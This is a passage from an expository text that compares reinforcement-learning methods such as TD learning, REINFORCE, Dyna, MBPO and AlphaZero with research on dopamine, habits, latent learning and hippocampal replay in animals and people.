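Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons in the midbrain release across large parts of the brain. In the 1980s and 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from these neurons in macaques while the animals learned which cues came before a reward. At first the neurons fired in a burst when an unexpected reward came. After training, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the reward. If the reward failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual level around the time it was due. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, then compared the recordings with TD learning.

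TD errors follow the same pattern. Suppose a cue comes at an unpredictable moment, a reward of 1 follows it, and there is no discounting:

| Situation | TD error at the cue | TD error when the reward is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| After learning, reward arrives | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| After learning, no reward | 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The error at the cue doesn't fade with more training, because nothing predicts the cue itself.

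According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons in those experiments behaved this way. Later researchers found the same pattern in other species and tasks, and with other ways of measuring dopamine. If the burst strengthens recent behaviour, an action that produces the cue can gain strength before any food arrives, as Left did in the maze on a trip that brought no reward.

### Switching dopamine neurons on and off

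Recordings can't show whether the burst causes learning, so Steinberg and colleagues tested this with optogenetics, in which researchers make chosen neurons sensitive to light and control them through an optical fibre. They repeated the blocking procedure, but switched on the rats' dopamine neurons for one second whenever sugar water arrived during the sound and flashing light. If the burst acts as a reward prediction error, the rats should learn about the flashing light even though they fully expected the sugar water.

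On the first test trial, these rats spent more time in the port than two control groups, one that got the same laser pulses but lacked the light-sensitive protein and one that got the stimulation between trials. The test came a day after the last stimulation, so the learning had lasted at least that long. However, the evidence for this learning comes mainly from the first trial. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between the groups was only a trend (p = 0.055).

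Stimulation also slowed the loss of a learned response. When the researchers replaced the sugar water with plain water or nothing, rats that received stimulation at the usual moment of reward kept going to the port more than the controls did. Some of this difference remained the next day, without stimulation. When the researchers paired stimulation with one of two flavours of sugar water, the rats did not come to prefer that flavour, which suggests that stimulation did not just make the drink more rewarding.

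Other experiments support a causal role for dopamine in learning. Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, found that briefly stimulating dopamine neurons, to match their roughly 200-millisecond burst after a natural reward, was enough to reinforce an action in mice. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, researchers switched dopamine neurons in mice on or off, either when a picture appeared or when water arrived. Learning depended on the prediction error the neurons signalled after the outcome, not on the value they signalled before it. In other studies that Dudhabhate and Costa review, briefly switching the neurons off had the same effect as a disappointing outcome.

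The stimulated rats received no more sugar water with the flashing light than the controls did, but the light influenced their behaviour more. These results suggest that animals still try actions and retain them according to a score, but that the score is partly their own estimate, as in an actor-critic.

### Learning backwards from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that the dopamine signal only resembles a reward prediction error in the usual experiments. In their model, an animal that gets a reward searches its memory for events that preceded the reward more often than chance would explain, then uses those events to predict future rewards.

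The forward and backward probabilities can differ. Suppose a tone sounds 10 times an hour and food always follows, but another 30 portions of food arrive without a tone. The chance that food follows a tone is 100%, but only 25% of the portions come after a tone. Bayes' rule converts the second figure into the first by multiplying 25% by 40 portions and dividing by 10 tones. In Jeong's model, the dopamine response signals whether an event's cause is worth finding, either because the event is rewarding in itself or because it appears to cause a reward.

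The researchers ran eleven tests for which the two theories made different predictions. They measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens core, the region with the strongest evidence for reward prediction errors. In the simplest test, mice with no experience of experiments received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The first drops were completely unexpected, so a reward prediction error should start high and shrink a little as the mice get used to them. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so the growth probably didn't just reflect them learning to like sugar water.

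Several other results also went against standard TD learning:

- When the delay between a cue and its reward grew permanently from 3 to 9 seconds, the mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue did not shrink as discounting would imply.
- After the reward stopped, the response to the cue outlasted the licking.
- When the cue still always led to a reward but extra rewards came without it, the response to the cue fell faster than it did when rewards stopped altogether.
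- In a sequence of two cues and a reward, the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. By their calculation a TD learner would have learned nothing, but every mouse learned the task.

Jeong and colleagues concede that some TD model might fit all this, because modellers are free to choose what counts as a state. That freedom makes TD theories of the brain hard to refute, which protects them but is also a weakness. The model Jeong and colleagues propose still uses prediction errors, but they are errors about how often events happen.

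The dispute has continued. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that animals learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in direct proportion to the gap, so the total time they need to learn stays the same even when the number of rewards varies twentyfold. A model that learns by looking back from each reward explains this naturally, while a standard TD model would need an extra rule for its learning rate. However, Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a cue's effect more when they come unannounced than when another cue signals them, which they took as evidence for forward prediction. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the two cues as equivalent, so that a reward after either one helps to preserve what they learned about both.

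Retrospective learning resembles the law of effect in that it starts with the outcome and credits what came before. In most other ways, it makes animal learning look less like selection. The animal keeps an estimate of what causes what, which could support many different actions, whereas the law of effect only strengthens a response. The mice's dopamine response to the cue appeared long before they began licking in anticipation, so they seem to have learned about the cue before they had a response to it that a reward could strengthen.

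Some experiments have found that dopamine is also involved in learning without reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another. Dopamine release tracked the rats' errors in predicting these cues and, later, in predicting reward. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments in which researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons after a cue. The rats learned to associate the cue with whatever came next, but the cue didn't become valuable in itself. If dopamine helps animals learn which event follows which, retention can't follow a reward score, because some of this learning involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa count such findings among the strongest challenges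 to the standard theory, and expect the field either to improve the theory greatly or to abandon it.

### Repeating an action because it is familiar

Dopamine neurons also respond differently depending on where they send their signals. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) examines those that reach the tail of the striatum, the rear part of a large structure involved in choosing actions. Mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, which indicated whether to go to the left or right port for a reward. Dopamine in this region rose when a mouse turned toward the side opposite the recording site. It hardly responded to rewards, even when they were larger or smaller than usual.

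The response to a turn shrank as the mice learned which way to go. It grew again when the mice made the same turn after the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that the signal is an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it predicted that action.

To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers stimulated dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mice made their choice. The mice did not turn more often on the stimulated trials, but over the session they came to favour the side they had been choosing when stimulated. Stimulation at the time of the outcome had no such effect. Mice with damage to this region learned more slowly and never performed as well as healthy mice.

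If the animal's prediction is its current probability of taking the action, the action prediction error for the chosen action is 1 − π(a|s). REINFORCE multiplies the same quantity by the return. A learner that uses only the action prediction error is therefore like REINFORCE with every return set to 1, and its updates cancel out on average. In the researchers' simulation, a system of this kind kept choosing at random.

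Now suppose a second system, trained on rewards, makes the mouse go left after 80% of high tones, while the first system predicts 50%. The first system's preference for left rises at first by an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 times the step size, and it keeps rising until the system also predicts 80%, so it learns to copy the reward-trained system. In the simulation, the two systems together learned faster than the reward-trained system alone. The results in mice fit this account, since silencing the tail of the striatum began to affect their choices consistently only once they were right more than 65% of the time.

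On its own, this kind of learning is less like selection than the law of effect is, because the animal retains actions according to how often it performs them, whatever the result. When it is combined with reward learning, its role is closer to that of inheritance. Reward learning identifies which actions lead to reward, and this kind of learning preserves them, even if the reward later varies for a while.

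### Dopamine as a learning rate

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) gives an account of animal learning that is closer to selection than value learning is. Thirsty mice heard a tone 1.5 seconds before they received a drop of sweetened water. The water came whatever the mice did, but they gradually learned to collect it faster, partly by licking before it arrived. A model that adjusted its behaviour directly, as REINFORCE does, fitted data from nine mice better than a model that learned values.

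In the fuller model, the brain compares how quickly the mouse collected the water with how quickly it expected to. The difference, called the performance error, determines the direction of learning, and dopamine determines only its speed. Surprisingly, the model predicts that extra dopamine on trials when a mouse licks early should reduce early licking. A mouse that licks early is already performing near its best, so chance variation will mostly make it slower than expected. Its average error is therefore negative, and extra dopamine speeds up learning from negative errors. If the average error is −0.2, for example, doubling the learning rate doubles the downward change. If dopamine instead added a positive error of 0.5, early licking would increase.

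The researchers stimulated dopamine neurons when the water arrived, either only on trials with early licking or only on trials without it. The stimulation lasted 0.15 seconds and roughly doubled the natural response.

| Stimulation | Effect on early licking if dopamine reinforces behaviour | Effect if dopamine sets the learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, on trials with early licking | more | less | less |
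| Brief, on trials without early licking | less | more | more |

A much stronger stimulation, lasting half a second, reversed the result on trials with early licking, as if the dopamine had now acted as a positive error. This is a problem for many earlier experiments, because researchers often use stimulation stronger or longer than a natural burst. Steinberg and colleagues, for instance, stimulated for one second at a time in their blocking test. But Kim and colleagues reinforced actions with brief pulses, so duration can't be the whole explanation. The decisive experiment also used small groups of five and six mice.

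If Coddington and colleagues are right, mice vary their behaviour and change it according to how well it worked, without first learning what each situation is worth. That is close to pure selection, although their performance is still compared with an expectation. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object that no policy-gradient method is free of value. REINFORCE needs the return as a measure of an action's success, and the return is a one-sample estimate of Q(s,a), which the learner uses once and discards. They are right about the mathematics, but for selection it matters a good deal whether the estimate is stored. A return just observed is the actual result of that action, while a stored value also includes the results of other trials.

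### The selectionist reply

Behaviour analysts in Skinner's tradition can explain much of this without predictions. A stimulus that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding in its own right, which they call a conditioned reinforcer. In the 1930s Skinner let rats hear the click of a food dispenser before feeding them, and the rats then learned to press a lever that produced only the click. On this view, the dopamine response moves to the cue because the cue has become a reinforcer. Room A likewise became a conditioned reinforcer for going Left in the maze.

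Conditioned reinforcement can't explain blocking by itself, because food that follows the tone and light should strengthen the response to both. John Donahoe, José Burgos and David Palmer proposed an answer in *A Selectionist Approach to Reinforcement* (1993). Their unified reinforcement principle is meant to cover both Pavlov's experiments and Thorndike's. Food makes an animal respond, for example by salivating, and it reinforces only if this response differs from what the animal was already doing. It then strengthens the connection between the stimuli present and the responses under way. In a blocking experiment the tone already makes the animal salivate, so the food changes the animal's behavior very little and does little to strengthen the response to the light.

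They also built the principle into simulated neural networks. There the reinforcing signal is the change in the activity of simulated dopamine cells from one moment to the next:

d = activity now − activity a moment ago

Before learning, food raises the activity from 0 to 1, so d is 1. After learning, the cue raises the activity to 1 and the food keeps it there, so d is 1 at the cue and 0 at the food. This quantity is closely related to the TD error. It also fits the stimulation experiments, since a laser that drives the dopamine cells creates a discrepancy directly.

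The principle shows that a theory of selection can include discrepancy without assuming that the animal consults its expectations. But it requires a looser idea of selection. The food's effect on learning about the light depends on earlier trials with the tone, so the second mark of pure selection is missing here too. The dopamine response to errors in predicting neutral cues is a harder problem, because these cues don't obviously make an animal do anything. Donahoe and his colleagues could point to small reactions, such as turning to look, but they would need to show that these reactions account for the learning.

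### The law of expect

Robert Bolles suggested in 1972 that expectancies could entirely replace Thorndike's habits as an explanation of reinforcement. In his account, an animal learns what outcome follows a stimulus and what outcome follows a response, and acts on both. *The Law of Expect or a Modified Law of Effect?* (Blaisdell, Stolyarova and Stahlman, 2016) makes a narrower proposal about the source of variation in behaviour. Its law of expect holds that behaviour becomes more variable as the expected reward gets smaller, less likely or more delayed.

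In one experiment that they review, rats pressed a bar under two cues. Presses always earned food under one cue but only on 25% of trials under the other. The timing of the presses varied more under the second cue. The two kinds of trial came in random order, so hunger, the time since the last meal and the overall supply of food can't explain the difference. Blaisdell and colleagues also showed pigeons six coloured discs that signalled chances of food from 100% down to 0.6%. When food was less likely, the birds' pecks were more scattered over the screen and more irregular in time. The same happened when the food didn't depend on pecking.

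This adds to Staddon and Simmelhag's distinction between variation and selection, because the animal's history of reward affects both. It only partly weakens the fourth mark of pure selection, because a low expectation of reward makes the pigeon vary its pecks more without directing them to a particular spot. Similarly, some bacteria mutate faster under stress, and most of the extra mutations are useless or harmful.

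Blaisdell and colleagues conclude that both the law of effect and the law of expect are necessary. They simulated a modified version of the law of effect, which explained some but not all of the findings, and they found that the law of expect also leaves some unexplained.

*Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes an older experiment from Edward Tolman's laboratory whose results are hard to reconcile with nearly every theory here. Rats ran down a maze nine times for bran mash, which they liked. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and even more slowly than rats that had always received seeds. If rewards only strengthened behavior, the seeds should not have slowed the rats at all. A reward prediction error explains why they slowed down, since the seeds were worse than expected, but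 not why they became slower than the rats that had always received seeds. One disappointing trial should have moved their estimate only part of the way from the value of mash to the value of seeds, so they should still have run faster than those rats.

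## Planning with a model, in machines and animals

A value estimate records how good an action has turned out to be, but not what the action leads to. An agent that also learns this has a model, which here means anything that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and an action. In model-based planning, the agent chooses actions by first computing their consequences in the model. Methods without a model, such as REINFORCE and Q-learning, are called model-free.

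### Working backward through the maze

A planner can find the best course by starting at the end, a procedure known as backward induction. For each action it computes

Q(s,a) = r + γV(s′)

and takes V(s) to be the highest Q(s,a) in that state. If an action can lead to several states, the planner averages V(s′) over them, weighted by their probabilities.

In the two-room maze, with no discounting, room A is worth 4 and room B is worth 3, because those are the rewards for the best action in each room. Going through a door gives no reward, so Left is also worth 4 and Right 3. A planner that knows the maze therefore goes Left on its first visit. It avoids the detour that occurred under selection because it values each room by the best action available there.

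The planner's knowledge may well come from earlier trials. If it has spent time in each room, and has walked through each door on a day when the rooms were empty, it has tried every part of the best course but never the whole course.

Suppose the reward of 4 is a food. The agent eats it outside the maze, falls ill, and no longer wants it. The planner replaces the 4 with 0. Room A is now worth 0 and room B is still worth 3, so the planner goes Right on its next visit. It can do this only if its model predicts which food is in room A, because a model that stored only the number 4 would be as out of date as a cached value.

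A Q-learner with cached values of 4 for Left and 3 for Right has to find out by going there. With a step size of 0.5, its values change like this:

| | Action 1 in room A | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the food loses its value | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| After one unrewarded trip | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| After two unrewarded trips | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first trip leaves Left at 4, because the learner updates Left on entering room A, when it still values the room at 4. After the second trip, Left and Right are only equal in value. Plain REINFORCE could take even longer, because a return of 0 changes none of its preferences. A policy that had come to favour Left would start to change only once it happened to go Right.

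### Dyna and its imagined steps

Planning at the moment of choice requires computation for every choice. Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1991, plans between choices. After each real step, the agent makes an ordinary Q-learning update and corrects its model. It then picks a state and an action from memory, takes the predicted reward and next state from the model, and applies the Q-learning update as if the step had happened. It repeats this simulated step as often as time allows.

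In the maze, a Dyna agent whose model already contains the new payoff can simulate action 1 in room A, then Left, and then repeat both. Its value for Left falls from 4 to 3 and then to 2, and it goes Right on its next visit. The values are cached, as in Q-learning, but the agent updated them without another trip through the maze, using a model it had learned from real steps.

Michael Janner and colleagues published a well-known modern version, Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), in 2019. It adds a learned model to soft actor-critic (SAC). A set of neural networks learns to predict the next state and the reward, and the program uses them to simulate short sequences that start from real, stored states. By default, about 95% of the steps in each training batch are simulated.

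*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compared MBPO with SAC on two sets of simulated robot tasks that run on the same physics engine. MBPO learned faster than SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym. With the same settings, it usually did worse than SAC on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and on six of those it never improved on a random policy. Removing the imagined steps from MBPO turns it into SAC, which learned those six tasks, so the imagined steps must have caused the failure. A second Dyna-style program also failed on the same six tasks but succeeded when its imagined steps were removed.

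To test whether an inaccurate model was the cause, the researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which made every imagined step correct. The agent improved on tasks where it had failed completely, but on four of the six tasks in this test it still didn't consistently learn faster than SAC.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) then found two faults in how MBPO learns its model. The networks predict the next state and the reward together, and their scales differed so much that training gave the reward too little weight. Predicted rewards clustered near zero even for stored steps with much higher real rewards, and the critic learned values near zero as a result. The networks also predicted the change in the state instead of the next state itself, which made their predictions more uncertain on these tasks. Correcting both faults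 let MBPO beat SAC on five of seven tasks where it had previously failed (the earlier paper counted six failures), and it still did well in Gym. Correcting only one was not enough. The two exceptions were hopping tasks, on which MBPO had not caught up with SAC even with a perfect model, so something else probably goes wrong there.

These failures differ greatly from selection, because the score that trained the policy came mostly from predicted rewards, and the predictions were wrong even where the agent had already received the real reward.

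### Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

The rules of chess and Go are an exact model, but there are far too many possible games for backward induction. Monte Carlo tree search examines only a small part of them. AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, guides the search with a neural network. For any position, the network gives a prior probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

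The program runs hundreds of simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the tree, picking at each position the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value that earlier simulations found after this move, P is the network's prior, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a new position, the program adds it to the tree, uses the network to estimate its value, and includes that estimate in the averages of all the moves that led there.

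Suppose the network gives move X a prior of 0.8 and move Y a prior of 0.2. After ten simulations, X has had eight of them, with an average value of 0.1, and Y has had two, with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, X scores 0.1 + 0.28 = 0.38 and Y scores 0.5 + 0.21 = 0.71, so the next simulation follows Y. If Y keeps looking better, it might get 80 of the first 100 simulations.

AlphaZero then plays one move, with a probability that depends on these counts. Training pushes the priors toward the counts and the estimate toward the result of the game. So the prior for Y rises from 0.2 toward 0.8 even if AlphaZero plays X in this game and wins, whereas REINFORCE would have strengthened X. The result of the game directly trains only the estimate, and the search compares the moves that AlphaZero doesn't play entirely within the model.

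MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in 2019, runs a similar search without being given the rules. It converts its observations into an internal state, and a learned network predicts the next internal state and the reward for each action. Training improves its predictions of rewards, values and move choices, but doesn't require internal states to match real positions. MuZero plays legal moves in the real game, but its search can include moves that the rules forbid.

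A model of this kind can leave out whatever doesn't affect value. In *λ-AC*, Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't need to predict how the clouds will move. They also prove that MuZero's way of learning values is biased in environments that involve chance. MuZero compares the value of the state its model predicted with a target taken from the state that really followed. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 4 or a state worth 0. Even a perfect model simulates its own toss, so its predicted state will differ from the real one half the time. With the correct values, the squared error is 16 when the states differ and 0 when they match, which averages 8. If MuZero values both states at 2, the squared error is always 4. Training therefore pushes MuZero toward the wrong values, even though the model is right. The bias disappears if this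 comparison trains only the model and another method learns the values.

### When planners find errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick plans that it overrates, much as an actor exploits its critic's errors. If all plans are equally good and each independently has an even chance of being overrated, the highest estimate is too high with probability 7/8 when there are three plans and 1,023/1,024 when there are ten. A wider search therefore makes the planner more likely to pick an overrated plan, unless its estimates also improve.

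In a small world, acting quickly corrects errors in the model. If the maze planner's model wrongly predicted a reward of 10 for action 2 in room B, the planner would go there, take the action, receive 2 and correct the model. Pure selection favours actions only for rewards already received, so it would never have favoured this one because of the predicted 10.

Go programs have errors that training by self-play did not correct. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, which first appeared in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo, a very strong program that uses methods like AlphaZero's. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. Its most successful method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the opponent then surrounded and captured. KataGo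 didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games with no computer help during play.

The rules of Go are known, so KataGo's model was exact and the errors were in the network's estimates and priors. More search made KataGo harder to beat in this way but didn't remove the weakness. KataGo had learned by playing itself and probably met such rings too rarely for real losses to correct its estimates.

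KataGo's developers have since added positions of this type to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: a different network design and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

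### Rats that learned a maze without food

Psychologists argued about planning in animals long before any of these programs existed. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with fourteen choice points. Rats that found food at the end every day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food improved only a little. A third group found food for the first time on day 11, and on day 12 they made about as few errors as the rats that had found it every day. Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that the rats had formed a map of the maze, which they began to use once there was food at the end.

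The law of effect does not easily explain this result, because for ten days there was no food to strengthen the correct turns. But getting out of the maze may have been a small reward. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes a clearer case. Thirsty rats learned to press a lever, some for plain water and others for salty water. The experimenters later deprived both groups of salt and let them press the lever, which now gave nothing. The rats that had earned salty water pressed more. Because they had not needed salt during training, a need for salt could not have made those presses more rewarding at the time, so the rats must have learned what the lever produced.

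Tolman's work on shortcuts has held up less well. In his sunburst maze, 56 rats first learned a roundabout path to food. He then blocked that path and offered many others, one of which led straight toward the goal. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly, with little evidence that rats take the shortcut. In the original test, the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have taken the shortcut by heading for the lamp, without any map.

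Tolman's laboratory also studied rats that paused at a choice point and looked back and forth, a behaviour called vicarious trial and error. According to Dolan and Dayan, rats that did this more learned better, the behaviour declined with training, and damage to the hippocampus abolished it.

### Devaluing the reward

Outcome devaluation experiments apply the maze example to animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the food unattractive by following it with illness or letting the rat eat its fill. The rat then gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces food. If the rat presses less than a rat whose food is still attractive, it must be using knowledge of what the lever produces. The test must omit food, because otherwise the rat could learn from new, disappointing outcomes, as the Q-learner did.

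Experimenters teach rats two actions for two different foods and devalue only one food, to control for the possibility that illness makes the rats less active or puts them off the whole situation. In a human version that Dolan and Dayan review, people ate one of two foods until they wanted no more of it. They then chose the action for that food less often, in a test where neither action produced food.

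Long training can remove the effect. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits Adams with this discovery, which later studies replicated. In Adams's 1982 experiments, rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less after the food lost its value, while rats that had earned food with 500 presses kept pressing about as much as before. Psychologists call the first behaviour goal-directed and the second a habit. The two depend on different parts of the rat's dorsal striatum. Damage to the inner part makes habits appear early, and damage to the outer part keeps behaviour goal-directed even after long training.

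This pattern resembles a planner gradually handing over to a Q-learner, but animals don't always plan first and form habits later. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less for devalued food. Those with 2 days already behaved as if by habit. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that in many studies actions do not become habitual even after extensive training. Habits seem to form most readily when there is only one action and one food, and when food becomes available after varying delays, so that pressing more brings little extra food.

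The evidence that overtraining produces habits is weaker still in humans. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people with long training kept responding for a food they no longer wanted, while people with little training did not. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining, but longer training did not make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of them. People sometimes responded for devalued outcomes, but they did so after short training too. *The evaluation of devaluation*, which used money in place of food, also found no effect of training. It suggests that earlier experiments may not have devalued the food properly, in which case some people who seemed to be acting out of habit were still working for something they wanted.

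### The two-step task

Devaluation normally gives one test per subject. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that compares the two kinds of learning on every trial. Seventeen people each made 201 pairs of choices. The first choice was between two symbols. One led to the first of two screens 70% of the time and to the second otherwise, and the other symbol did the reverse. Each screen offered two more options, whose chances of paying money changed slowly.

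The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone picks the left symbol, lands on the screen it leads to only 30% of the time, and wins. The law of effect favours the left symbol, because it led to a reward. Suppose the win raises the value of that screen by 0.2. A planner then raises its value for the left symbol by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and for the right symbol by 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it becomes more inclined to choose the right symbol, even though it last chose the left.

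| Last trial | Law of effect | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | repeat |

People used both model-free and model-based methods. Reward made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person, the median weight was 61% on the model-free values and 39% on the model-based ones, though the weights varied a good deal between people.

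Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, an area that receives many dopamine signals and had been linked to model-free learning. Its activity followed prediction errors based partly on the transition probabilities, more so in people whose choices relied more on planning. So the reward prediction error in the human brain may draw on a model.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, show by simulation that model-free strategies can look like planning under some conditions. For example, a person could learn by trial and error the habit "after a win on the second screen, pick the right symbol", since following it brings slightly more reward. Their choices would then show the planner's pattern without any planning at the time. The task's transitions must also be random enough to tell the strategies apart, but the more random they are, the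 less a planner gains. The 39% is therefore better evidence that people learn about the task's structure than that they look ahead on each trial.

### Replay in the hippocampus

Recordings from the hippocampus come closer to showing what an animal considers before it moves. This brain region contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular spot. When a rat pauses, the cells for a whole path can fire in quick succession, which is called replay.

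Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded up to 250 cells at a time in each of four rats. The rats searched 36 wells in an open floor, two metres square, for liquid chocolate. Every second reward came from the same "home" well, which changed each day. While a rat paused elsewhere, its cells traced paths between 40 centimetres and two metres long in about a tenth of a second. These paths ended at home more often than at any other well. They also matched the route the rat was about to take much better than the route it had just taken. This was still true in the first 19 trials of each day, when the rat had not yet gone home from that starting point that day.

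Those results suggest planning, but a later experiment with a different task did not. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021), four rats looked for a large reward in one of eight arms of a maze. The reward stayed in that arm until the rat had collected it between 4 and 15 times, and then moved. Rats were neither more nor less likely to choose an arm after replaying it. Instead, replay favoured arms that had often held the large reward in the past, even after it had moved, and arms that the rat had not visited lately. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay preserves memories for later use.

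One task required finding a new route across an open floor, while the other required remembering which of eight familiar arms was rewarded. Replay may also serve more than one function. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After seeing the outcome, they replayed paths they had visited less recently.

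A third possibility is that replay trains the animal, as imagined steps train the agent in Dyna. Roscow, Howe and colleagues (2025), in *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals*, fitted four learning models to rats' choices in a maze over several days. The model that fit best replayed experiences with large reward prediction errors more often, and the other three used random replay, replay of rewarded experiences, or no replay. Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, likewise argue that the hippocampus can generate training data for the rest of the brain as well as possible futures for planning.

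Replaying a real experience departs little from selection, since it reuses an old result. But Gillespie and colleagues also cite a study in which rats replayed shortcuts they had never taken. If such sequences change what a rat does next, the change depends partly on a path that exists only in the rat's model.

### Gallistel's case against the law of effect

An animal can also use what it knows about the world without looking ahead. Animals with two sources of food usually divide their time between them in proportion to what each yields, which psychologists call matching. Gallistel argues in *Deconstructing the Law of Effect* that trial and error can't produce matching, because animals adjust the division too quickly.

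The rats in his experiment worked for pleasurable brain stimulation by holding down either of two levers. Each lever set up a reward at random intervals and kept it until the rat collected it. In one pairing, the intervals averaged 7.1 and 62.5 seconds, or about 8.5 rewards a minute and 1 a minute. These rates hardly depend on how a rat divides its time, as long as it checks both levers fairly often. If it spends half its time at each, a minute at the rich lever brings about 17 rewards and a minute at the poor one about 2. A rat that follows the law of effect would shift toward the rich lever until it spent about 90% of its time there, at which point a minute at either lever would bring about 9.4 rewards.

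So trial and error can explain where the rat ends up. But if the levers then swap schedules, a rat learning by trial and error has to move from 90% to 10% through the divisions in between, trying each for long enough to tell which lever is yielding more reward. Gallistel and three collaborators changed the schedules without warning in the middle of two-hour sessions and observed more than 100 changes in behaviour. Rats often completed the shift within five rounds of visits to the two levers, and sometimes within one. They began to shift about as soon as a statistician with the same record of rewards could have detected the change.

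Gallistel concludes that the rats' policy stayed the same. On this account, a rat estimates the income from each lever, and a fixed, probably innate rule uses the two estimates to determine how the rat divides its time between the levers. Learning changes only the estimates. He adds that people and pigeons keep matching even in experiments where matching gives them the lowest possible overall return, which is hard to explain if matching is maintained by its consequences.

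This is good evidence against the slow adjustment of two response strengths. It is weaker evidence against the law of effect in general, because these rats had already experienced many unannounced changes. Reinforcement in earlier sessions could have taught them to move quickly to whichever lever had become more rewarding, and such a learned rule would also produce abrupt shifts. Networks can learn such rules too, as the section after next describes. If Gallistel is right that the rule is innate, natural selection shaped it, but the rat's behaviour during the session changed through estimation.

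### The marks that planning lacks

When the maze planner goes Left on its first visit, it chooses among courses it has never taken, so the first mark of pure selection is missing. The second is missing too, because the planner chooses by predicted rewards. The fourth is the most clearly missing, because the agent performs an untried course because of its score. The third is partly present. The choice follows the score, but a planner that computes everything afresh doesn't need to retain the result. Dyna and AlphaZero retain it in their cached values and priors.

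The fact that the planner learned the parts of the course by trying them does not restore the missing marks. Sexual reproduction also puts tested genes together in combinations that no organism has carried before. But the new organism then has to live or die, and nothing in the process forecasts which combinations will do well and produces only those. (Whether the comparison of imagined plans is a selection process in its own right is the subject of the next section.)

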